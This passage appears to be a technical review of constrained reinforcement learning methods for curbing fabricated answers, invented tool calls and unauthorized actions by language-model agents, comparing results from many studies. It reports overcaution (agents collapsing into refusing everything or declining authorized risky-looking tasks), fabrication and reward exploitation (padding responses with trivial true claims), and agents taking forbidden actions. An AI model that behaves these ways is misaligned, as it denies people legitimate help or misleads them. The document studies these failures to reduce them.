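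This score needs a separate reward for correctness, because on its own it can reward a model for getting fewer answers right. With accurate confidence, a model that is right 30% of the time averages 0.79, while one that is right 10% of the time averages 0.91 because its failures are easier to predict. Adding 2 points for each correct answer raises the averages to 1.39 and 1.11, so the better model scores higher.

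In the experiments, the small model would have answered 47% of the questions it could nearly always get right when training began, and about 80% when it ended. The larger model reached 98%, with 94% accuracy. A small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal activations, so these results don't show whether a model can learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models only for accuracy, then used a separate confidence estimator to decide which answers to withhold. At the same share of questions answered, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than three methods that train models to abstain. The advantage was smallest over TruthRL, which uses rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons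 with it. Changing the reward for abstaining barely altered how many questions TruthRL answered, whereas a confidence threshold can be adjusted freely.

A developer could meet a 5% limit without a multiplier by measuring fabrication at several such thresholds and choosing one that complies. But an agent's confidence has to be estimated before it acts, because a program that can withhold a doubtful answer may not be able to undo a message the agent has already sent.

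### Would an adaptive multiplier prevent the collapse?

The fixed penalty in these experiments stays in force after a model stops answering, whereas a multiplier would shrink to zero. An agent that abstains on everything has a fabrication rate of zero, five points below a 5% budget. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier would then fall by 0.005 per step, from 4.5 to zero in 900 steps. After that, a wrong answer would carry no penalty, and any chance of success would justify an attempt.

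None of the experiments described here tested a multiplier on fabrication alone for this problem, so what follows is inference. The agent would have a reason to start answering again but almost no opportunity to learn to do so. At an answering probability of 0.002%, only about one in 50 batches of 1,000 episodes would contain an answer. The multiplier would also fall too slowly to prevent a collapse as fast as the one Che and colleagues observed, since it could drop by only 0.05 in ten steps.

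Starting the multiplier at zero might be safer than starting it high. It would then rise gradually and begin to fall as soon as the fabrication rate dropped below the budget, perhaps before the agent had stopped answering. If the agent did stop answering and later started again, there would be little or no penalty on fabrication, and the rate could rise well above 5% before the multiplier grew large enough to lower it.

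The closest existing test is the adaptive reward in *To Answer or to Abstain*, which falls when the agent abstains more often than its estimated success rates warrant. Refusal rates settled within 20 to 30 steps, even in agents without prior search training. But this reward can fall as low as −1, so it can penalize abstaining. A multiplier on fabrication cannot go below zero, so it can remove the penalty for wrong answers but cannot penalize excessive refusal.

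### Adding a second limit

The standard remedy is a second constraint that an agent cannot meet by refusing everything, such as Han's limit on refusing harmless requests. The equivalent for fabrication would use the reward

r − λ × fabrication − μ × over-refusal,

where μ is the multiplier for over-refusal. An agent that refuses everything has an over-refusal rate of 100%. With a limit of 10% and a step size of 0.1, μ would rise by 0.09 per step, so refusing would quickly become expensive.

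Limiting how often an agent refuses requests it could have completed requires labels for those requests. A minimum for utility, such as completing at least 60% of all requests, needs no such labels. But the developer has to account for task difficulty when setting it, because even a perfect agent would fail the 60% minimum if more than 40% of requests were impossible. Some methods, including *CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), use both.

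A second limit is probably better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, because the push from the over-refusal penalty is also multiplied by p(1 − p). At an answering probability of 0.002%, even a multiplier of 10 gives a push of only 0.0002.

The second limit, on refusal, may also be unnecessary if the basic reward already favours acting. Han removed this limit in one run where the basic reward gave credit for useful answers to harmless requests, and the model still refused only 3% of new harmless requests.

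### When both limits cannot hold

Two reasonable limits can be impossible to meet together. In the example with 100 requests, the best agent within a 5% fabrication limit gets 51.25 requests right, so no agent can meet that limit and also complete 60% of requests. Completing 60% would mean fabricating on at least 10.8% of requests.

A primal-dual program has no step that detects such a conflict. If μ now denotes the multiplier for the completion requirement, a correct answer adds 1 + μ to the objective and a fabrication subtracts λ, so the agent's behaviour depends on the ratio λ / (1 + μ). The agent declines all the uncertain requests and completes too few if the ratio is above 1.5, and attempts them all and fabricates too often if it is below.

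If both multipliers have a step size of 0.1 and the agent responds to them immediately, the ratio hovers around 1.5 while λ rises by about 0.004 per step and μ by about 0.003, and neither ever settles. On average, the agent fabricates on about 9% of requests and completes about 57%, so it breaks both limits. The developer could release a version at either extreme, with a fabrication rate of 2.5% or 14.5%.

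Ceilings on the multipliers change the result. With a ceiling of 10 for each, λ reaches its ceiling first, and μ then hovers around 5.7. The agent completes 60% of requests on average but fabricates on 10.8%, more than twice the budget. If the ceiling for μ were 2, μ would reach its ceiling first and λ would hover around 4.5. The fabrication rate would average 5%, but the agent would miss the completion requirement. A developer who considers fabrication more serious than missing the completion requirement should therefore set a much lower ceiling for μ than for λ.

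A multiplier that keeps rising can signal such a conflict. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that, when each state has its own limit, the multiplier grows without bound in states where no policy can meet the limit. But a multiplier can also rise because it lags behind an improving agent or because the detector is biased, as in Han's experiment. When Han raised the refusal limit from 10% to 26% to allow for that bias, the multiplier on refusal ended at zero. The model still helped with 9.5% of new harmful requests, compared with 7.1% in the matching run with calibrated scores.

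A developer could check whether the limits conflict before training with them. If a model answers everything and reports its confidence, the developer can calculate the completion rate and fabrication rate at every confidence threshold. If some threshold gives at least 60% completed and at most 5% fabricated, the two limits are compatible. If none does, the developer would need a more capable agent, a better confidence estimate or looser limits.

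## What have constrained methods achieved on false answers and unwarranted actions?

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought primal-dual training to language models. The researchers trained one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximized the average helpfulness score while a multiplier enforced a limit on the average harm score. After three rounds of training, each with new human judgments, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated its responses as more helpful. The researchers had set a limit on the average harm score, not on the share of harmful responses, so they did not choose the 2.45% rate. They also tested seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the changing multiplier. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense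 of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the multiplier did. The successors to *Safe RLHF* listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also limit harmful responses, not false ones.

Researchers have since applied the approach to four problems closer to fabrication: confident errors by search agents, answers that no evidence supports, mistakes that people tend to overlook, and wrong decisions in a simulated clinic.

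### Confident errors by search agents

In *Deliberative Searcher*, Yin, Wang and colleagues trained agents that search for documents, read them and give an answer with a confidence from 0 to 10, where 5 or more counts as high. An answer is reliable if it is correct with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and the constraint requires at least 90% of answers to be reliable. A low-confidence answer works much like an abstention, since the agent is warning the user not to depend on it.

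Averaged over five benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave confident wrong answers to 2% of questions. R1-Searcher-7B, a search agent of the same size from another group, gave them to 54%. The two agents were about equally accurate, at 35% and 34%.

These figures hide a cost, which the published averages are enough to calculate. The agent is correct on 0.35 of questions and confidently wrong on 0.02, so it is wrong with low confidence on

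1 − 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.63.

The agent's reliability is 0.75, where an answer counts as reliable if it is wrong with low confidence or correct with high confidence. Wrong answers with low confidence make up 0.63 of the total, so correct answers with high confidence make up 0.75 − 0.63 = 0.12. Another 0.23 are correct answers with low confidence, about two-thirds of all the agent's correct answers.

The same calculation for other models gives the following results per 100 questions.

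| Model | Correct, high confidence | Correct, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Wrong, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher-7B | 34 | 0 | 54 | 12 |
| Deliberative Searcher-7B | 12 | 23 | 2 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before training | 30 | 1 | 41 | 28 |
| Deliberative Searcher-72B | 32 | 16 | 9 | 43 |

A user who ignores low-confidence answers gets 22 fewer correct answers and 52 fewer wrong ones from the small trained agent than from R1-Searcher. That tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone who considers a confident error at least half as bad as a correct answer is good. The larger agent loses less because only a third of its correct answers are low-confidence. It gives a slightly larger number of confident correct answers than the same model did before training, and less than a quarter as many confident errors.

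The rate of confident errors also depends on the denominator here. For the small agent, they make up 2% of all questions but about 14% of its confident answers. For the large agent, they make up 22% of confident answers.

All three trained agents, including one based on a DeepSeek model, missed the 90% target in these tests, averaging 75%. The small agent's reliability was only 59% to 74% on the three benchmarks that also supplied training questions. It reached 89% and 86% on two harder tests that required live web searches, but it got 85% of those questions wrong, so giving every answer low confidence would have scored 85%. On each of the five benchmarks, an equally accurate agent could have come within one to four points of the small agent's reliability by giving every answer high confidence or every answer low confidence, whichever scored better.

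The finer confidence scores contain more information than this comparison suggests. Weighting the large agent's answers by confidence made a vote over four attempts per question as accurate as a simple majority vote over 16. A developer might therefore recover some of the low-confidence correct answers by choosing a different threshold after training.

The choice of constraint may also have made the agent too cautious. The constraint treats a correct answer with low confidence as being as bad as a confident error, and the small agent's violations were 23 points of low-confidence correct answers and 2 points of confident errors. GRPO may have added to this caution. If training divided by the group's standard deviation, as usual, even a tiny multiplier would have strongly rewarded low confidence whenever all five sampled answers were wrong, because those answers differed only in format and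 confidence. Such groups must be common for an agent that gets only a third of questions right.

Yin, Wang and colleagues compared their adaptive multiplier with only one fixed penalty weight, 0.1. With that weight, the agent began giving low confidence to every answer around step 100. The adaptive multiplier started at 0.01, so the fixed run initially weighted reliability ten times as heavily. The researchers did not test a weight that starts low and rises on a preset schedule, which would need no constraint. They accept that a suitable fixed weight may exist but argue that finding one for each model takes an extensive search.

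They also did not report results for an agent trained the same way but for correctness alone, so the effect of the constraint on accuracy is unknown. Training as a whole raised the small model's accuracy from 21% to 35%. Better searching does not explain the drop in confident errors. When the untrained model received the documents that the trained agent found, it still gave confident wrong answers to 41% of questions on the familiar benchmarks, compared with 5% for the trained agent.

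### Answers that no evidence supports

Jiang and colleagues studied a vision-language model that, unlike a search agent, can't look for better evidence and has only the picture and text it is given. In one example, the picture supports the year 2019 and the text gives 2020. Each question comes in four versions: both sources are right, only the picture is right, only the text is right, or both are wrong. The model should answer the first three versions and abstain on the fourth.

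Their method, CARGO-VL, sets three limits. The model may answer at most 35% of the questions for which both sources are wrong, abstain on at most 10% of the questions it could answer, and lose at most five points of accuracy from its level before reinforcement learning. The method also adds a consistency reward for handling all four versions of a question correctly.

The table shows results on new questions, averaged over three runs. The last column is the share of responses to conflicting or false evidence that gave an answer found in neither source.

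| Training | Correct when only the picture is right | Did not repeat the evidence when both sources are wrong | Answer found in neither source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | 43.8% | 92.2% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 43.1% | 96.8% | 13.7% |
| CARGO-VL | 48.1% | 98.2% | 7.3% |
| CARGO-VL with fixed penalties | 44.9% | 94.0% | 19.6% |
| CARGO-VL without the consistency reward | 44.9% | 95.4% | 22.4% |

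CARGO-VL invented answers about half as often as ordinary GRPO with the same training data and number of updates, and it lost no utility. Its accuracy across the three answerable versions was 82.4%, up from 80.7% before reinforcement learning, so it stayed well above the accuracy floor by this measure.

The results do not show whether the model met the other two limits. When both sources are wrong, the benchmark gives credit for abstaining and also for an answer that matches neither source. The 35% limit is meant to restrict such invented answers, so the score of 98.2% could include many violations. The model failed on 17.6% of answerable questions overall, and on 51.9% of those where only the picture was right. If all these failures were abstentions, it was well over the 10% abstention limit, but if most were wrong answers, it was within it.

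The constraint alone also does not explain the improvement. The version in the last row kept the multipliers but had no consistency reward, and it invented answers more often than ordinary GRPO, which had no constraint. Only the version with both the multipliers and the consistency reward invented answers less often than GRPO.

The version with fixed penalties subtracted 1.5 for an unsupported answer and 0.5 for a needless abstention, and had no term for lost accuracy. Jiang and colleagues did not tune these values, and they were probably much larger than the adaptive weights. The program updated each multiplier after every fourth of 256 training steps, or 64 times, with a step size of 0.05. If the multiplier on unsupported answers started at zero, it could have reached 1.5 only with an average excess of

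1.5 / (64 × 0.05) = 0.47, or 47 percentage points.

The model would have had to answer an average of 82% of the questions it should have declined over the whole run. A fixed penalty of 0.2 or 0.3 would have been a more informative comparison. Heavy penalties could explain why the fixed-penalty version abstained on 42.0% of questions in a second benchmark, compared with 1.1% for CARGO-VL, but not why it also invented more answers.

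The multipliers had limited ability to affect training in any case. Training compared only two responses to each set of four versions. With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of equal size and opposite sign, however far apart the scores are, so a multiplier can affect training only when it changes which response scores higher.

### Mistakes that people tend to overlook

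In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a constraint to reduce errors that users may not notice, such as describing a boat as wooden when it is made of something else. Users can more easily reject an error such as describing a cloudy sky as cloudless. To measure this difference, the researchers asked 65 volunteers to check claims about pictures, with five people judging each claim within 20 seconds. The penalty for an error is the share of people who did not judge the claim correctly. If two of five people were right, a wrong answer to that question has a penalty of 0.6. A correct answer always has a penalty of 0.

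The constraint limits risk, the researchers' term for the average cost over these questions. Their method, DAPO-V, builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups of responses that are all correct or all incorrect. They avoided dividing by the standard deviation because that would have cancelled the weights.

Discarding groups creates a problem for any constraint, because the remaining groups do not represent all questions. For example, if a model always answers 60% of questions correctly, always gets 10% wrong, and is right half the time on the other 30%, its error rate is 25% overall but 50% among the groups DAPO keeps. Pang and colleagues therefore measured risk before discarding anything. When they measured it only on the groups DAPO kept, the final risk was higher for all three models they trained.

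Each cell in the table gives overall accuracy followed by risk, multiplied by 100.

| Model | No risk penalty | Fixed weight 0.5 | Fixed weight 1 | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.0% / 16.9 | 72.3% / 15.8 | 73.6% / 15.3 | 72.8% / 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.8% / 12.4 | 78.8% / 12.1 | 77.5% / 12.4 | 78.3% / 11.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 77.3% / 14.6 | 77.4% / 14.0 | 78.5% / 12.3 | 79.0% / 11.8 |

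The adaptive multiplier gave the lowest risk for every model. A fixed weight gave both Qwen models higher overall accuracy than the adaptive multiplier did, by 0.9 and 0.5 points. On the questions people find hardest to check, training with the adaptive multiplier gave accuracy 5.8 to 9.7 points higher than training without a risk penalty.

Pang and colleagues do not specify which budget the test runs used, so it is unclear how many of the models met it. They report that a budget of 10 gave the best results on separate validation questions, and they use 14 to illustrate how training progresses. All three adaptive models exceed a budget of 10, but only the smallest exceeds 14, by 0.7.

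This is the best of the comparisons with fixed penalties, because the researchers tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and used the same update formula for the fixed and adaptive versions. Only the path of the weight over time differs, which makes the adaptive version's advantage harder to explain. Its multiplier starts at the equivalent of a fixed weight of 0.5 and moves slowly. If two-thirds of the training questions have human ratings, as in the whole collection, 50 updates at five points over budget would raise it to about 0.87. A weight that stays between 0.5 and 1 should give results between those of the two fixed weights, yet the adaptive runs had lower risk than both.

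The timing of the penalty might matter, or the differences might partly be chance. The adaptive version's risk was only 0.5 to 0.9 below that of the better fixed weight in the table, and the researchers had 715 hard-to-check questions to split among training, validation and testing. Another result conflicts with the theory. With a budget of zero, the multiplier can only rise, so risk should be at least as low as with a looser budget. It was higher for all three models, at 15.2, 12.0 and 13.1.

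The constraint did not reduce utility, which is less surprising here than it would be for a limit on fabrication. Needless refusals count as wrong answers, so the model cannot reduce its risk by abstaining. Every correct answer raises accuracy, and on questions with human ratings it usually lowers risk too. The constraint mainly changes which errors training penalizes most. The resulting models also scored slightly higher on two tests of general ability than models trained without a risk penalty.

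Pang and colleagues then tested how easily people could spot the remaining errors. They asked three versions of the LLaVA model to describe pictures and guess boldly about unclear details, then showed ten people 100 false statements from each version. The participants recognized 70.0% of the false statements from the original model, 60.0% of those from the version trained without a risk penalty, and 77.2% of those from the version trained with DAPO-V. Training for accuracy alone had left errors that were harder to notice, which a limit on the plain error rate would not have revealed.

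### Wrong decisions in a simulated clinic

The three studies so far concern answers, but *GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions about what to do. The agent plays a general practitioner who can question a simulated patient, perform examinations, order tests, make a diagnosis, and then either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. The 2,428 cases come from real consultations, and two senior physicians checked each one. Treating a patient who needed a specialist is an unwarranted action, while referring a patient whom a general practitioner could have treated resembles an over-refusal.

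The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the constrained version of GRPO that normalizes reward and cost separately. They set two limits: no wrong choices between treatment and referral, and an average of no more than $100 in tests per consultation.

| Training | Needed referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals | Correct diagnoses | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 21.1% | 40.4% | $445 |
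| GRPO with a combined reward | 83.6% | 28.5% | 48.5% | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 82.1% | 26.1% | 52.2% | $435 |

The constrained agent missed both limits by a wide margin. It chose correctly between treatment and referral in 51.0% of the test cases. Treating everyone would have been right 58.6% of the time, since 284 of the 485 patients could be treated locally.

This model probably can't meet a limit of zero wrong decisions. Under that limit the multiplier can never fall, and Chen and colleagues capped it at 6 to keep training stable, so once it reached 6 it would have stayed there and acted as a fixed penalty.

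The agent could certainly meet the limit on test costs, since it could order no tests. Yet training reduced spending by only $10, even though the multiplier on cost should have kept rising while the agent was so far over the limit. The published results do not explain why the multiplier had so little effect.

The original model rarely referred patients, which probably made referral harder to learn. If it referred patients who needed it 10.4% of the time, independently on each attempt, 42% of groups of eight attempts would contain no referral. As noted earlier, a multiplier has no effect on such groups. They would be more common if the model treats some patients on every attempt, as it probably does. Training on examples of justified referrals first might give reinforcement learning more referrals to learn from.

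Chen and colleagues gave the unconstrained method a fairer test than the other studies did, trying several combinations of reward weights and penalty sizes for both methods and reporting the best for each. The constrained agent did better on every measure, but often by very little. It missed three fewer referrals out of 201 than the other trained agent. It made correct management decisions 51.0% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the other agent, and each figure has a standard error of 2.3 points. The two methods also normalize rewards differently, so even a real difference might not come from the changing multiplier.

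Larger models without this training also made many referral errors. Of the sixteen models in the main comparison, Huatuo-o1, a medical model with 72 billion parameters, missed the smallest share of needed referrals (39.3%), but it also referred 60.2% of the patients it could have treated. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most correct diagnoses but missed 67.2% of needed referrals, so a model can be better at diagnosis and still be poor at deciding when to refer a patient.

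### Actions the user has not authorized

Whether a computer agent's action is warranted often depends on permission, and the agent may learn what it is permitted to do only partway through a task. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) define the goal as completing as many authorized tasks as possible while keeping the rate of forbidden actions at or below ε. To test this, they built 1,000 sets of four related tasks. Each set includes a task that looks risky but is authorized and one that looks routine but requires a forbidden action.

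Most of the tested agents avoided forbidden actions far more reliably than they completed authorized tasks that looked risky. GPT-5.5 avoided forbidden actions in 99.5% of the routine-looking tasks but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorized ones. The ordinary version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 97.4% and 37.1% on the same two measures, while an "uncensored" version scored 66.4% and 90.2%. Under a 5% limit on forbidden actions, the ordinary version would pass and the uncensored version would not, even though the ordinary version fails most of the authorized tasks.

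Yang and colleagues added a small separate model that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned during the task, instead of training the agent itself to respect a limit. On average across ten systems, agents completed the authorized tasks that looked risky 18.2 percentage points more often and avoided forbidden actions 5.4 points more often. Since both improved on average, much of the agents' earlier caution had not been necessary for safety. Training the original agents with a multiplier might have achieved some of the same improvement, but only if they could learn to use the evidence about permission that the extra model uses.

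### Limits on tool fabrication

No published study appears to have tested a constrained method on tool fabrication while training an agent's capabilities. The two closest cases each lack an essential part of such a test.

*ToolRLA* (2026) addresses a relevant behaviour, calls to invented tools, which fell in its tests from about 8% after imitation training to less than 1% after GRPO. Three safeguards contributed: the instructions list every valid tool at each step, a program rejects any call to an unlisted tool and returns the valid list, and about 5% of the imitation examples show an agent recovering from such a rejection. None of these safeguards sets a target rate for training to enforce. The paper reports only their combined effect with GRPO, so the contribution of each is unclear. The program's check is the kind of per-action filter described at the start, so it cannot detect a false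 statement about what a real tool returned.

*CAPO* (2026) uses constrained optimization to limit how often an agent makes unnecessary tool calls and how often it asks a person for help, with multipliers that start at 1 and adjust to the measured rates. But it trains a second model to rewrite the agent's instructions and leaves the agent unchanged. It also doesn't limit fabrication, since an unnecessary call to a real tool is not a fabrication, and asking for help can be an honest response to a missing tool.

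Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing materials. They would repeat the tool training from *The Reasoning Trap*, add requests whose necessary tool is missing, and put a multiplier on the fabrication rate for those requests. The budgets of 35% and 5% discussed earlier are natural ones to try. A fair comparison would also include several fixed penalties, with the same normalization, starting model and amount of tuning. The result to beat is the DPO model's task reward of 0.34 at a no-tool fabrication rate of 55.8%.

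## Can fabrication fall without a constraint and without losing utility?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, DPO lowered fabrication but erased about half of the reward gained in training, and the paper's abstract calls such a loss unavoidable. Several methods without a fabrication constraint test that claim by changing what training rewards or which situations it includes.

The most informative comparison is with the same model trained the same way but without the method. If the method lowers fabrication without lowering utility, it has improved on ordinary training. If it lowers both, it may only have moved the model to a more cautious point on the same trade-off between fabrication and utility. A developer could perhaps have reached that point by withholding the ordinary model's least confident answers.

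### A separate reward for abstaining

Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual questions gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a false answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives abstention a reward of 0 instead.

They trained two models on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. Each cell gives the average share of correct answers followed by the share of false ones.

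| Model | Original | Ordinary reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

Compared with the ordinary reward, TruthRL lowered the share of false answers by 29 to 58 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of correct answers by 6 to 10 points in every row. Llama with documents gave one fewer correct answer for every 3.7 false ones it avoided. Many developers would accept that trade, but it still reduces utility.

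The models abstained selectively. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time and gave false answers to the rest. Llama trained with the ordinary reward gave false answers to nearly all the questions.

TruthRL also did much better than DPO. After one round of DPO, the same Llama model gave 51.1% false answers and 41.0% correct ones. After three rounds, each with new preference pairs, the figures were 31.7% and 44.3%, but a fourth round made both worse. TruthRL gave about as many correct answers as the best DPO version, and its rate of false answers was 13 points lower. So DPO's losses are a poor guide to what other methods must lose.

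These results are consistent with the collapse into abstention that Che and colleagues describe, which happens only if answering every question loses reward on average. On CRAG with documents, the original Llama model was right on 48.8% of questions and wrong on 43.5%, so answering earned slightly more reward than it lost. The model did collapse when Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that compared answers letter by letter and marked many correct ones as wrong. The published scores imply that the resulting model answered no CRAG questions correctly.

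### Better answers or better abstention?

Zhang and colleagues examined where TruthRL's advantage comes from by comparing methods that answer the same share of questions. After training, the number of errors is

errors left = original errors − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A trained version abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which the original got wrong, and corrects a net 4 answers among the other 70. It makes 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%. If a threshold withheld the original model's answers to the same 30 questions, 16 errors would remain in 70 answers, or 23%.

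Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, the original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained. The researchers then withheld the original model's answers based on semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly, and 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL was no better than this method at choosing when to abstain. Its advantage came from better answers, with a net gain equal to 5.1% of the questions answered.

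Training for accuracy alone can provide that gain. As reported earlier, accuracy training followed by a separate confidence threshold had a slightly lower average error rate than TruthRL at the same share of questions answered. TruthRL therefore reaches a good point on the frontier, but there is little evidence that it moves the frontier beyond what accuracy training and a threshold can achieve.

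### Rewarding only responses without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that applies to long responses as well as short answers. A program retrieves documents related to the response, and a language model looks for contradictions between the response and the documents. The reward is 1 if the model finds none and 0 if it finds any.

A reward for the share of correct claims would be easier to exploit than the binary reward. A response with eight true claims and two false ones would score 80%, and adding ten trivial true claims would raise the score to 90% without removing either false one. The binary reward would be 0 for both versions.

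However, an abstention earns 1, the same as a correct answer. By Chow's rule, the threshold for answering is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, so abstaining is better whenever the model has any doubt. Two other parts of the training discourage such abstention. One is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. In one comparison, a penalty strength of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative responses, and 0.003 prevented them. The other is a rule that stops training if the model's score drops by more than 10% on any test of general ability.

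The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, which had already had its ordinary post-training. The last column gives the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming.

| Further training | False claims in long responses | False answers to short questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 |
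| Reward for share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 |

The binary reward reduced the rate of false claims in long responses by 39.3% relative to the original model, with no loss of general ability on average. It also did better on every reported measure than the same kind of training with a reward for general quality. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model stopped making were mostly false. This is good evidence that fabrication can fall without reducing utility.

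The results for short questions are less clear. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when the model had to answer every question, but it gave somewhat fewer correct answers when it could abstain. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, false answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the published figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, false answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a confidence threshold on the original model would have done as well.

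The stopping rule also helps to explain why the model kept its general ability. But the rule evidently did not protect the version trained on the share of supported claims, which lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses. Training for too long could explain some of that version's disadvantage.

### Training tool agents on paired situations

*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the tool-use problem, because it trains tool agents and uses the no-tool and distractor tests from *The Reasoning Trap*. It first examines what Qwen3-8B does when a tool needs a value the user hasn't supplied. The model's reasoning mentioned the missing value in 95% of responses, but the model asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case, it decided to ask for a phone number but then called the tool with "+1234567890".

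To train agents out of this, the researchers took recorded examples of tool use and changed one condition at a time. This produced five kinds of situation, each requiring a different action:

- The agent has everything it needs and should call the tool.
- Only the user can supply a missing value, so the agent should ask.
- Another tool can supply the missing value, so the agent should look it up.
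- The required tool is missing, so the agent should decline.
- The task is already complete, so the agent should stop.

They built about 30,000 examples and linked 55% of them to a counterpart. An agent fails in the first situation if it always declines, and in the other four if it always calls the tool.

Training combines two signals. The first is a reward for completing a short interaction correctly, which is zero if the agent calls the tool before it has the required information. The second comes from comparing the agent's situation with a paired counterpart. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of each token the agent wrote, once in the actual situation and once in the counterpart, with a description of the right course of action in each. Training encourages tokens that are more probable in the actual situation and discourages those that are more probable in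 the counterpart. For example, when the user hasn't given a phone number, training discourages reasoning that assumes the number is known, because that reasoning is more probable in the counterpart, where the user has given it.

The table compares the full method with training on the same data using only the first signal.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on multi-turn tasks | No-tool rate | Distractor rate |
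|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 39.8% | 49.9% | 28.4% |
| | Outcome reward only | 46.9% | 54.7% | 31.8% |
| | StateAlign | 48.3% | 44.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
| | Outcome reward only | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |
| | StateAlign | 55.2% | 56.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 47.6% | 53.9% | 20.7% |
| | Outcome reward only | 54.3% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| | StateAlign | 54.8% | 45.0% | 22.6% |

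The outcome reward alone raised both fabrication rates at every model size. Adding the comparison between situations lowered both rates by 3 to 12 points without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly, but the gains are small enough to be chance. The agents also did not become much more reluctant to act. When the otherwise missing value was available, Qwen3-8B called the right function 97.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% before training.

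Training with StateAlign therefore gave better results than training the same model without it. It also lowered both rates relative to the original models, except for the distractor rate of Qwen3-14B. In one of two models trained from other families, IBM's Granite-4.2-8B, the no-tool rate fell from 20.8% to 10.5% while accuracy rose from 49.4% to 53.8%.

Much of the benefit comes from the choice of training data. With a simpler single-step reward, Qwen3-8B had a no-tool rate of 63.3% after training on one of the original data sets and 55.6% after training on the constructed situations. The latter rate is about the same as with the full method. Accuracy was also higher with the constructed data, at 51.9% compared with 47.2%.

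The runs with only the outcome reward resemble the experiment proposed earlier for separating the effects of reasoning and reward. These agents reason before they act, and training rewards them for declining when the tool is missing. Their fabrication rates rose by 2 to 5 points, while the no-tool rate in *The Reasoning Trap* rose by 55 points. This suggests that rewards that never favour declining caused much of the larger rise, although the models and the amount of training also differ.

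All three Qwen models still fabricated in 44% to 56% of no-tool requests, far above a 5% budget. Measured rates for the same model also differ between studies. For the original Qwen3-8B, Lu and colleagues report a no-tool rate of 59.8%, while Yin and colleagues found at most 5.4%. On the distractor test, Lu's group reports 28.2% and Yin's at least 36.2%. The two groups must have used different instructions, settings or judging, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

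### When one error replaces another

Training that reduces an agent's invented tool calls can lead it to invent answers instead. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and declining. Ordinary GRPO on these decisions lowered the tool-hallucination rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 41.5% to 5.7%, but raised the rate at which the model wrongly answered without a tool from 17.1% to 24.8%.

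Their own method increases the reward for a correct decision when the model assigns it a higher probability than a wrong one. This version had a tool-hallucination rate of 17.8% and wrongly answered without a tool in 5.1% of cases. It made more correct decisions than the GRPO version (80.8% compared with 72.5%) and scored higher on a broader test of tool use (48.0 compared with 39.0). It was the better agent overall, but a constraint on tool hallucination alone would have favoured the GRPO version, so a constraint needs to include both errors.

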